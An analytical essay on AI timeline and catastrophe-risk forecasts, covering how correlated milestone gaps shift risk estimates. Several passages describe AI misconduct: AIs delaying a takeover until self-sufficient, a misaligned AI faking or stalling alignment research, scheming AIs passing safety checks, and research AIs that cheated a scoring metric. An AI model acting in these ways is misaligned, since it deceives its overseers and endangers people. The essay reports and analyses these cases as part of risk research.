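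*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive, treats dependence more simply. One of its two methods starts from the date when AI would reach a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic then list seven things such an AI might still be unable to do, including handling very large codebases, working without outside feedback, and doing all this cheaply and fast. They estimate each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Lifland's median estimates range from 1.4 months for handling several projects at once to 18 months for very long tasks.

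Lifland and Jurkovic sampled the gap lengths with a positive correlation, because whatever makes one of these abilities hard to achieve probably makes the others hard too. To see the effect, suppose there are only two gaps, each equally likely to last one year or five.

| Total length of the two gaps | Independent | Correlation of 0.8 | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 45% | 50% |
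| 6 years | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 10 years | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| Average | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

Correlation between the two gaps leaves their average total at six years but makes very short and very long totals more likely, which can change the overall risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% if the gaps total two years, 20% if they total six and 10% if they total ten. The overall risk is then 25% if the gaps are independent and 30% if they are perfectly correlated, because the extra chance of a two-year total raises the risk more than the extra chance of a ten-year total lowers it.

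The effect grows with the number of gaps. With seven gaps like these, the chance that all are short is 0.8% if they are independent and 50% if they are perfectly correlated. A forecaster who splits a stretch of progress into more pieces, and draws each one independently with the same proportional uncertainty, becomes more confident about the final date without having learned anything. This resembles the multiple-stage fallacy, except that it makes extreme dates, rather than the event itself, look improbable.

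### Titotal's critique and the interpolation bug

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast. One of its main targets was the method that extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a faster-than-exponential curve, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

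Titotal objected that the evidence for this curve was weak, that the curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly, and that its shape largely determined the answer. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore makes the horizon infinite by the end of 2028, however short it was in March 2025. The next table shows the time needed to reach a horizon of ten working years, Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder, before counting any help from AI.

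| Horizon in March 2025 | Accelerating curve | Steady doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 months | 73 months |
| 14 seconds | 41 months | 100 months |

Assuming that AI in 2025 was 64 times less capable delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by only four months on the accelerating curve, but by 27 months with steady doubling. If the forecaster chooses the accelerating curve, the prediction therefore depends little on the data about current AI.

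Lifland had already moved his median from this method from 2027 to 2029 in May, after other feedback. In December 2025 the team added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, but they kept an accelerating curve in their next model. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite date. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point. It doesn't show that the bend has begun, or that 10% is the right rate, so it answers only part of titotal's objection.

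The December notes also admit to a bug. The forecast had to estimate how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times faster now and will make it 8.5 times faster at that milestone. The team meant to interpolate the extra speed, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5, so that the halfway figure would be

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

The code instead interpolated the whole multiplier, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06, so modeled progress at the halfway point was about 64% too fast. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the bug made their median for the superhuman coder about nine months too early. It mattered more than an error in one gap would have because it shortened all of them, and drawing the gaps with the right correlation does not correct a shared error.

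Lifland's own forecast was less affected. His overall median in April 2025 was 2030, well after the dates his models gave, because he had allowed for mistakes he didn't know about.

### One trajectory instead of separate gaps

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both earlier models that December. It no longer relies on people's estimates of the time between milestones. Each simulation draws one set of assumptions about computing power, the number of human researchers, how quickly AI improves and how much harder new ideas become to find. It then calculates a single path of AI progress and records when that path reaches each milestone.

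The first milestone is now the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder because the AI doesn't have to be as fast or cheap. After that, the important skill is research taste, choosing good experiments and learning from the results. The later milestones include the superhuman AI researcher, the superintelligent AI researcher, and a new one, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last milestone is superintelligence.

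The calculation itself now produces the dependence between milestones. In a simulation where research taste improves quickly, for example, every later milestone comes sooner. The early and late parts of the path are also linked, partly because some assumptions make automation more powerful both before and after coding is automated. The project also correlated the assumptions that control progress in coding with those that control progress in research taste.

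The strength of the link can be seen in how long each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes relative to the one before. In the April 2025 model, this ratio was about 0.7. If the first doubling took six months, the first four would take 15 months and all later ones together another five. In the new model's median case, research taste alone gives a ratio of 1.2, so the first four doublings would take 32 months and each further one would take longer still. Overall, 17% of simulations accelerate at least as sharply as the old model, but the share rises to 35% among those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Learning that coding had been automated early would therefore roughly double the estimated chance of that kind of takeoff.

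Kokotajlo wasn't sure this correlation had the right sign. He thought that if AI takes longer to automate coding, companies will have built up so much computing power by then that the remaining milestones could follow extremely fast. This is the hardware overhang argument applied to the gaps between milestones. If he is right, a later first milestone tends to be followed by shorter gaps, and the total time to superintelligence is less uncertain than the model implies.

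With Lifland's median assumptions and an accelerating time horizon in both models, the new model moved the forecast for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the difference to a smaller effect from AI-assisted research before the milestone, and about a year each to updated estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing needed for experiments. The old model also didn't account for software improvements becoming harder to find, which the team said they hadn't realised when they built it.

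A single trajectory removes the need to choose correlations between gaps by hand, but it makes the milestones harder to dispute one at a time. A reader of the April forecast could replace 19 years with 50 and see how the date changed. In the new model, the reader has to change an assumption about research taste or computing power, which moves all the milestones. This is more realistic, but one wrong assumption can make all the dates wrong in the same direction.

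### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) then changed how they dated this milestone. They did not want to rely on time horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods and averaged the results, with each forecaster choosing the weights.

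The first new method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that this factor was 2 in August 2026, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The amount above 1 therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

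The second new method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, then used this trend to work out when AI would be capable enough to generate that much.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, since he said he had chosen the inputs without working out what they implied. But the methods are far from independent, because he chose the inputs for all three and the full versions share one model of computing power and automated research. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore reassuring about the choice of yardstick,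 but much less so about the assumptions the methods share.

The final forecasts for the Automated Coder still differed widely:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The August update also changed the later gaps. Earlier versions assumed that each software improvement took effect immediately, but a company often has to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm. The update simulates these training runs, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

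Brendan Halstead adjusted the gap between the Automated Coder and TED-AI directly. He thought the model produced too many very long gaps because it leaves out AI that designs and builds better hardware. He therefore gave each simulation a maximum length, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years or no limit. A gap that the model put at eight years would average 5.75 years after this change. He also thought real research might have delays that no model includes, so he gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. A two-month gap would then average three months. These limits narrow the range of possible totals, which correlation widens. Halstead chose the limits by judgement, so the resulting range depends on his judgement as well as on the model.

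### The condition that nothing slows AI down

The forecasters had never agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments or companies holding AI back. In August they settled on forecasting what will happen if AI progresses as fast as technically feasible. The 2025 timelines forecast similarly excluded deliberate slowdowns, major supply chain disruptions, and disasters such as a pandemic or nuclear war.

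These are therefore not the arrival distributions that a dated risk curve needs. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 if nothing slows AI down. They also think there is a 40% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the milestone's chance to 20%. The overall chance of arrival is

0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 20% = 47%.

This matters more in some forecasts than in others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give only a 38% chance of avoiding all five of their derailments by 2043. The risk may also be lower in futures with a deliberate slowdown, so a forecaster needs a separate risk estimate for each kind of future.

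### The November 2026 update

In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic. It estimated that AI progress there was about twice its historical rate, though its researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as meaning that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4%.

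In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, estimates that for overall progress to have doubled in speed, researchers must be working roughly ten times as fast. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as software, and AI hasn't sped up computing power in the same way, so software progress must have become two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. They also have to keep making up for the easy discoveries they have used up.

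In the November update, all the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI down a lot. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The November update also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Because their model simulates a single trajectory rather than separate gaps between milestones, they could use early measurements to update the forecasts for later milestones, as the chain rule requires. In one method, they kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median moved later, because the speed-up had then grown more slowly than in most of the simulations they had first kept.

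But the filter keeps only simulations that were very unlikely under the model. If the high speed-up has a cause that the model leaves out, these simulations may match the November figure by coincidence and predict 2027 poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also made simpler forecasts without the filter. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their own speed-up gave mid-2028.

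In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November, however, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings are compatible because they measure different things, but the speed-up matters more for the length of the gaps between later milestones.

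Other forecasters revised their estimates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to a single report. In a discussion introduced by Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. They agreed that even a 20% chance was enough to require a serious plan.

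### From capabilities to catastrophe

The November authors think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. That places much of the danger at the second of the original four milestones, well before superintelligence. But they don't give a probability of catastrophe conditional on reaching that milestone.

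The closest figures come from Lifland's 2022 thread, where he gave a 60% risk if AGI arrived in 2025–2030. The project now mostly avoids the term AGI, but in its charts the term means TED-AI. Multiplying the November forecast of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 by his 60% would give a 21–39% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI that arrives by then, assuming no slowdown. Lifland hasn't endorsed this calculation, and he made the risk estimate when he thought such an early date unlikely. The result also depends heavily on the 60%, which doesn't come from the project's models. The chain by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, adds risk after AGI.

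A forecaster also has to decide which milestone the risk belongs to, and small changes in a milestone's definition can move its forecast date by years. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the project cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that the effect is proportionally larger when the date is closer, so a change of definition can easily double or triple the median wait for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

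Under Cotra's own definition, AI research is fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she calls fairly arbitrary. If AI working alone could manage 10% of the company's normal pace today, and that share doubled every year, it would reach 25% in 1.3 years and the 75% that Cotra requires in 2.9 years. Two forecasters who agreed on every fact about AI could therefore differ by a factor of about two in how long they expect full automation to take, just because they chose different thresholds.

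Cotra's earliest milestone is adequacy, the point at which machines can keep a sector going after people leave it. This is a low standard, because output could fall to a small fraction of its former level as long as it didn't stop. No major sector has ever met it. If everyone stopped farming tomorrow, the tractors and harvesters would stand idle and people would starve.

The important milestone for extinction is AI self-sufficiency, which AI reaches when it has adequacy in everything it needs to keep itself running, including power stations, chip factories, mines and repairs. An AI that killed everyone before then would soon lose its electricity and be unable to replace broken hardware. This is why the AIs in *AI 2027* wait until they are self-sufficient before killing people.

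None of the project's milestones guarantees self-sufficiency. The project defines superintelligence in terms of cognitive tasks, and its model tests for it using jobs people can do remotely. A superintelligence might design excellent robots and still need people to build the first million. The model doesn't estimate how long AI would take to get from superintelligence to self-sufficiency. It could be a short time, since AI would need only enough machines to maintain and expand its supply chain, not enough to match the present economy.

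Other catastrophes don't require AI to be self-sufficient. Before then, an AI with no interest in its own survival could kill everyone, as could people who used AI to make a weapon. Humans could also permanently lose control while AI still depended on their labour, if it paid, deceived or threatened them into continuing to work. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the point of no return, a visible takeover and the death of every human. A forecaster who counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe should assign that risk to the point of no return, even if self-sufficiency, and the danger of extinction that comes with it, arrives years later.

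## Scott Alexander's chain from AGI to a point of no return

The AI Futures Project dates its milestones but gives no probability of catastrophe. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) estimates both. Alexander published the essay in June, after someone misinterpreted his views, to have one place to refer people to. He gives quartiles for the arrival of AGI and for the gap between AGI and the point of no return. He also estimates the chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity. He doesn't combine these figures into a dated risk curve, and they are consistent with very different curves.

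### The date of AGI and four gaps

Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates how long after AGI each of four further milestones will arrive.

| Milestone | Definition | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | AI actually does half of knowledge work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
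| Superhuman AI | AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though it may be a different AI in each | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Superintelligence | An AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Point of no return | Humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

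Alexander measures all four gaps from AGI, so they overlap. In the AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast, each gap started where the previous one ended. Adding up Alexander's medians as if his gaps were also consecutive would put the point of no return 34 years after AGI instead of ten.

Alexander bases his ten-year median for diffusion on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs once it was invaluable for them, and on AI's faster spread so far. Regulation accounts for nearly all of the chance that diffusion takes longer than ten years. For superhuman AI, he points to chess and Go, where computers went from beating some professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. He is less sure about superintelligence, because new technology usually depends on many people tinkering with earlier technology. If each advance takes more than a year to spread, no AI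 could fit a century of advances into one year, however intelligent it was.

He sees two main routes to the point of no return, superhuman AI that has spread widely and superintelligence that has spread to some unknown extent. An extremely persuasive AI might reach that point sooner by convincing people not to stop it. The AI must also be able to survive without people, but not necessarily straight away. If AI controls so much of the government and economy that people can no longer coordinate to change course, they have passed the point of no return even if AI still needs them to run the power stations.

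Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on dates, preferring Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. In November, the project moved its dates much earlier, so Alexander's quartiles may now be later than he would choose.

### From the point of no return to catastrophe

Alexander estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity, given how much effort companies currently put into safety. If companies put in only as much effort as ordinary business incentives encourage, he would estimate 50%. He calls the 20% figure his p(doom).

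If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential. The AIs might be partly misaligned, or loyal to a regime with abhorrent values. A bioweapon or a nuclear war might also strike on the way to superintelligence. The 30% applies only to the remaining 80% of futures, so the total is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%.

This is more than twice his p(doom). The AI safety leaders who answered the February 2026 survey gave a median of 25%, but their question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A comparison with their estimate should therefore include some of Alexander's other 24 percentage points.

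He gives less support for the 30% than for the 20%. He thinks a company that tried to align AI to its own bosses would need too many conspirators, and that even a successful coup would probably turn out fine, because a secure dictator in a world of plenty would have little reason to be cruel. He finds a coup by a government scarier.

The 24 points are also hard to date. A nuclear war between rivals racing to superintelligence would happen before the point of no return, while a dictatorship might become permanent long after it. The 20% is easier to place on a curve, because by definition nobody can stop an AI whose goal is to eliminate humanity after that point, even if the killing comes later.

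### An illustrative risk curve

We can draw a rough curve from one typical value in each quarter of Alexander's two distributions. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2027, 2030, 2039 or 2055, and the gap between AGI and the point of no return is equally likely to last 1.5, 6, 25 or 75 years. These illustrative values are not Alexander's own, but they fit his quartiles.

If the date and the gap are independent, there are 16 equally likely combinations. The world passes the point of no return by the end of 2040 in four of them, in which AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 and the gap is 1.5 or 6 years. The risk by then is

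4/16 × 20% = 5%.

If the shortest gap always follows the earliest AGI, the next shortest follows the next earliest, and so on, only four combinations remain. Two of them pass the point of no return by 2040, so the risk is 10%. The last column of the table reverses the pairing, so that the shortest gap follows the latest AGI.

| By the end of | Independent | Short gaps with early AGI | Short gaps with late AGI |
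|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.3% | 5% | 0% |
| 2040 | 5.0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2050 | 7.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 2060 | 11.3% | 10% | 15% |
| 2070 | 13.8% | 15% | 15% |
| 2100 | 15.0% | 15% | 15% |
| 2130 | 20.0% | 20% | 20% |

The three columns agree by 2100 because a 75-year gap always ends after 2100 and the shorter gaps always end before it. This is partly luck, since if the longest gap were 70 years, the first column would reach 17.5% by 2100 and the second would stay at 15%.

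Alexander's arguments mostly support the middle column. He expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, to bring AGI sooner and shorten the gaps after it. Shortages of computing power would delay AGI and lengthen those gaps. The last column fits the hardware overhang argument.

Alexander's quartiles alone allow the chance of passing the point by 2040 to be anything from 0 to 75%, which makes the risk by then anything from 0 to 15%. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) covers these limits, called the Makarov bounds, which apply when only the two separate distributions are known. The chance would reach 75% if, for example, AGI in 2027 came with a gap of 12 years, AGI in 2030 with a gap of six, and AGI in 2036 with a gap of two. It can't go higher because a quarter of the gaps last more than 50 years.

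All these dates also assume no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research. But Alexander sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return, and he thinks it could provide 20 to 50 more years. If such a pause were equally likely in all 16 combinations and always delayed the point of no return past 2040, the 5% risk by 2040 would fall to 3%. However, he expects a pause to be more likely if AGI takes longer, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

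Alexander decides that the 40% chance of a pause shouldn't lower his p(doom) from 20% to 12%. A pause is more likely in futures that were safer anyway, and he thinks it would mainly postpone the danger, perhaps for centuries. He puts the risk without a pause a few points above 20% and the overall risk a few points below it, then rounds both to 20%. If "a few" means two, the risk in futures with a pause is 12%, because 0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × 12% = 18%. Postponing the danger would lower a curve of cumulative risk by date in the earlier years, but it wouldn't by itself lower p(doom), which has no end date.

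Alexander estimates that a 30-year pause would carry a 5% chance each of self-destruction by bioweapons, by nuclear weapons and by gradual social decline, or about 14% in total if the three risks are independent. He still thinks a pause would probably be worth it, partly because it might not need to last 30 years.

### Mistakes in combining quartiles

One commenter on the essay offered to bet against AGI by 2027, reasoning that if it arrived by then, employment in knowledge work would be collapsing by the end of that year. Several others pointed out that this leaves out the diffusion gap. Alexander added that he wasn't sure employment would collapse at all, since AI already wrote most code and the market for programmers had barely changed.

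Another commenter accounted for the gap between AGI and its diffusion by multiplying the chance of AGI by 2027 (25%) by the chance of diffusion within three years (25%). This gave a 6.25% chance that AI would replace half of knowledge workers by 2030.

If the date and the gap are independent, the probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and then takes less than three years to spread is 1/16. This is a lower bound on the probability that AGI spreads by the end of 2030, because it could also arrive at the end of 2028 and spread within a year, or arrive at the start of 2027 and take three and a half years. If the probability is distributed evenly between Alexander's quartiles, with AGI possible from mid-2026, the total is about 8%.

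Without independence, 1/16 isn't even a lower bound. The chance could be zero if early AGI always spread slowly, and would be at least 25% if the quickest diffusion always followed the earliest AGI.

Adding medians causes a different error. It gives too early a date because the distributions are lopsided, as they are in the AI Futures Project's takeoff forecast. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034 and his median gap to the point of no return is ten years, which add up to 2044. In the illustration, the world passes the point by 2044 in only five of the 16 independent combinations, and the median is about 2056.

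The sum of the medians is correct if the date and the gap rise and fall together perfectly. The other quartiles then add up too, giving a 25% chance of passing the point by 2030. If the date and the gap instead move in perfectly opposite directions, the earliest possible date for passing the point in the illustration is 2045.

The most likely scenario is also a poor substitute for the median. In Alexander's most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and the point of no return comes around the late 2030s or early 2040s. This is consistent with a median in the 2050s, because a distribution with a long tail of later dates usually peaks before its median.

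Alexander makes a related slip himself. His median gap is four years for superhuman AI and ten for diffusion, and he infers that superhuman AI will come first in most futures. Medians alone don't imply this, as four equally likely futures show:

| Years from AGI to superhuman AI | Years from AGI to diffusion | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | Superhuman AI |
| 2.5 | 2 | Diffusion |
| 7 | 6 | Diffusion |
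| 20 | 15 | Diffusion |

Both columns fit his quartiles, but superhuman AI comes first only once. If the columns were independent, it would come first in ten of the 16 possible combinations of these eight values. He is probably right about the order, but his conclusion requires an assumption about how the two columns depend on each other.

### How the gap changes the risk

The curve above uses the same 20% for every gap, but Alexander's views suggest that the risk should depend on how much time people have. He estimates that p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that has years to work and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre team rushed by its company.

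Suppose the risk is 30% after a gap of 1.5 or 6 years and 10% after a gap of 25 or 75 years. The total is still 20%. But only the short gaps can end by 2040, so the risk by then rises from 5% to 7.5% if the date and gap are independent, and from 10% to 15% if short gaps follow early AGI.

Time matters because Alexander hopes that AI will do much of the safety work. He suggests that the dumbest AI that could solve the alignment problem might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since a company could run millions of copies to do the equivalent of centuries of work. If this AI arrives before any AI that could bring about the point of no return, it can solve the problem in time.

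In this argument, the risk depends partly on which of two milestones comes first. Suppose the risk is 5% if capable AI alignment researchers arrive in time and 50% if they don't, the figure Alexander gives for companies that make only ordinary efforts. An overall risk of 20% then requires a 67% chance that they arrive in time. If that chance were 33%, the overall risk would be 35%.

### Whether alignment research can come first

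Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that an AI able to escape human control could probably also do alignment research as well as top human experts. It would eventually need this ability to make its own successors share its goals. So someone would probably have AIs capable of alignment research for at least some time before a loss of control.

People who have such an AI may still not get useful research out of it. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet disempower humanity. He isn't sure there will be one, because AI might become dangerous before it becomes that useful. Even if there is one, development might move through it too fast for anyone to benefit. Better cybersecurity and monitoring would widen the sweet spot by raising the level of capability an AI needs to take over.

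Alexander's first objection to his own argument is that alignment may be unusually hard for AI to learn, because it involves philosophical questions, while AI companies train their models mostly on tasks with plenty of data and clear answers. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* went further, suggesting that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate, however hard people worked on automating alignment. The reader argued that companies can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, and can recover from a failure and try again, but people have to judge alignment themselves and may get it wrong.

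Experiments have shown that AI can already do alignment research when a score measures success. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the task was to find ways for a strong model to learn as much as possible from a weaker teacher model. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

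The best method also worked on mathematics problems (0.94) and, less well, on coding (0.47), but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Some of the AIs doing the research cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the stronger model to pick that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

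Chen, Wen and Kirchner then tested ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The automated researchers found training methods that reduced all ten, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the AIs had never seen. Experienced human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten, and the best AI method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AIs because they could test and revise about 150 methods, while the humans couldn't revise theirs.

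These results support Alexander's ordering, since AI was doing useful alignment research well before it could disempower anyone. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks could measure. Nobody can safely measure whether a much more capable AI would turn on people once it had the chance, which is what matters at the point of no return.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated research could go wrong on such questions even if no AI deliberately sabotages it. Training rewards an AI for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AIs that share weights and training data are also likely to make the same mistakes.

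They give the example of ten papers that all find the next AI safe and all rely on one unproven theory of how AIs behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is initially a 20% chance that the next AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would lower the chance to about 0.02%. If the shared theory makes all ten only as informative as one, they would lower it only to 11%.

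The danger also grows across generations, because the plan is for each AI to help check the next. If each of five checks had an independent 5% chance of passing a scheming AI by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 23%. Passing a check is also weaker evidence of later safety than passing a milestone in an ordinary cumulative chain, because a scheming AI that passed would behave well at first.

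Carlsmith is more hopeful about bootstrapping. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which people are fairly good at evaluating, and that AIs could do a huge amount of this research to develop better ways of checking the rest. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking a hard judgement into easier ones could help, but they know of no method that reliably combines the answers when they are correlated.

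The other main objection Alexander considers is that a misaligned AI might sabotage alignment research by only pretending to do it, and that AIs able to get away with this might arrive before AIs able to solve alignment. He replies that even a misaligned AI needs good alignment research, because it wants its successor to share its goals. It would have to do the real work in secret while giving people convincing fakes, and people might catch it with lie detectors or by playing AIs off against one another.

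This reply works best for an AI that expects a successor to replace it before the point of no return. An AI that expects to be in charge by then could stall, and do the real research once nobody could interfere. So the reply is weakest for the last generation before that point, and a short gap between AGI and the point of no return would leave few earlier generations.

Even honest and capable AI researchers would need enough time. Alexander's picture of millions of copies working for centuries assumes that more researchers means much faster progress, but he says elsewhere in the essay that nobody knows what happens when there is far more AI talent than computing power. If computing power limits AI research, it will also slow alignment research that depends on experiments. If it doesn't, the copies could also speed up capabilities and shorten the gap. Either way, we can't tell from the number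 of copies alone whether alignment research will finish first.

Companies and governments can influence that by deciding where to use the copies and when to slow down. Carlsmith notes that a pause inside the sweet spot gives capable AIs time to work on safety, while an earlier pause leaves most of that work to people. But he also thinks it reasonable to doubt anyone who races toward dangerous capabilities and promises to stop at the last moment, and earlier restraint might make later restraint easier by giving governments practice.

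## Bentham's Bulldog's five stages and Max Harms's objections

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed the book and multiplied five probabilities to get a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in 2026 that this was the multiple-stage fallacy, although Adelstein knew about the fallacy and thought he had avoided it. By contrast, Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, thought the result of a similar chain was far too high, so he divided it by eleven.

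### The five stages

Adelstein listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe and estimated the chance that each would work if the earlier ones had failed. The table instead shows the chance that each would fail.

| Stage | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People build superintelligent agents. | 90% | 90.0% |
| 2. Ordinary training does not align them by default. | 30% | 27.0% |
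| 3. More sophisticated alignment methods also fail. | 30% | 8.1% |
| 4. Near misses do not lead people to shut the AI down. | 40% | 3.2% |
| 5. The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone. | 80% | 2.6% |

The first stage has no deadline, and its 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe includes the possibility of a global ban. At the second stage, Adelstein relies mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward a model for responses that people prefer. He thinks today's models are friendly, and that they would already be contemplating takeover in their visible reasoning if this kind of training made AI dangerous. If RLHF fails, researchers can study the AI's internal workings, test it in fake scenarios, build lie detectors and get help from other AIs. He also expects a dangerous AI to do something terrible before it is strong enough to win, and people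 to react as they did to Chernobyl. Finally, there may be no cheap technology that can kill everyone.

Bentham's Bulldog first gave the last stage 70%, for a total of 2.3%. He raised it to 80%, for a total of 2.6%, after learning that advanced models could probably run on a personal computer. He doesn't find 2.6% reassuring, because he estimates that it makes a reader much more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car crash.

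Small changes to the inputs add up quickly:

0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 6.8%.

No stage has moved by more than ten percentage points, but the combined probability is 2.6 times as high. The two alignment stages matter most, because going from 30% to 40% increases a probability by a third, while going from 80% to 90% increases it by only an eighth.

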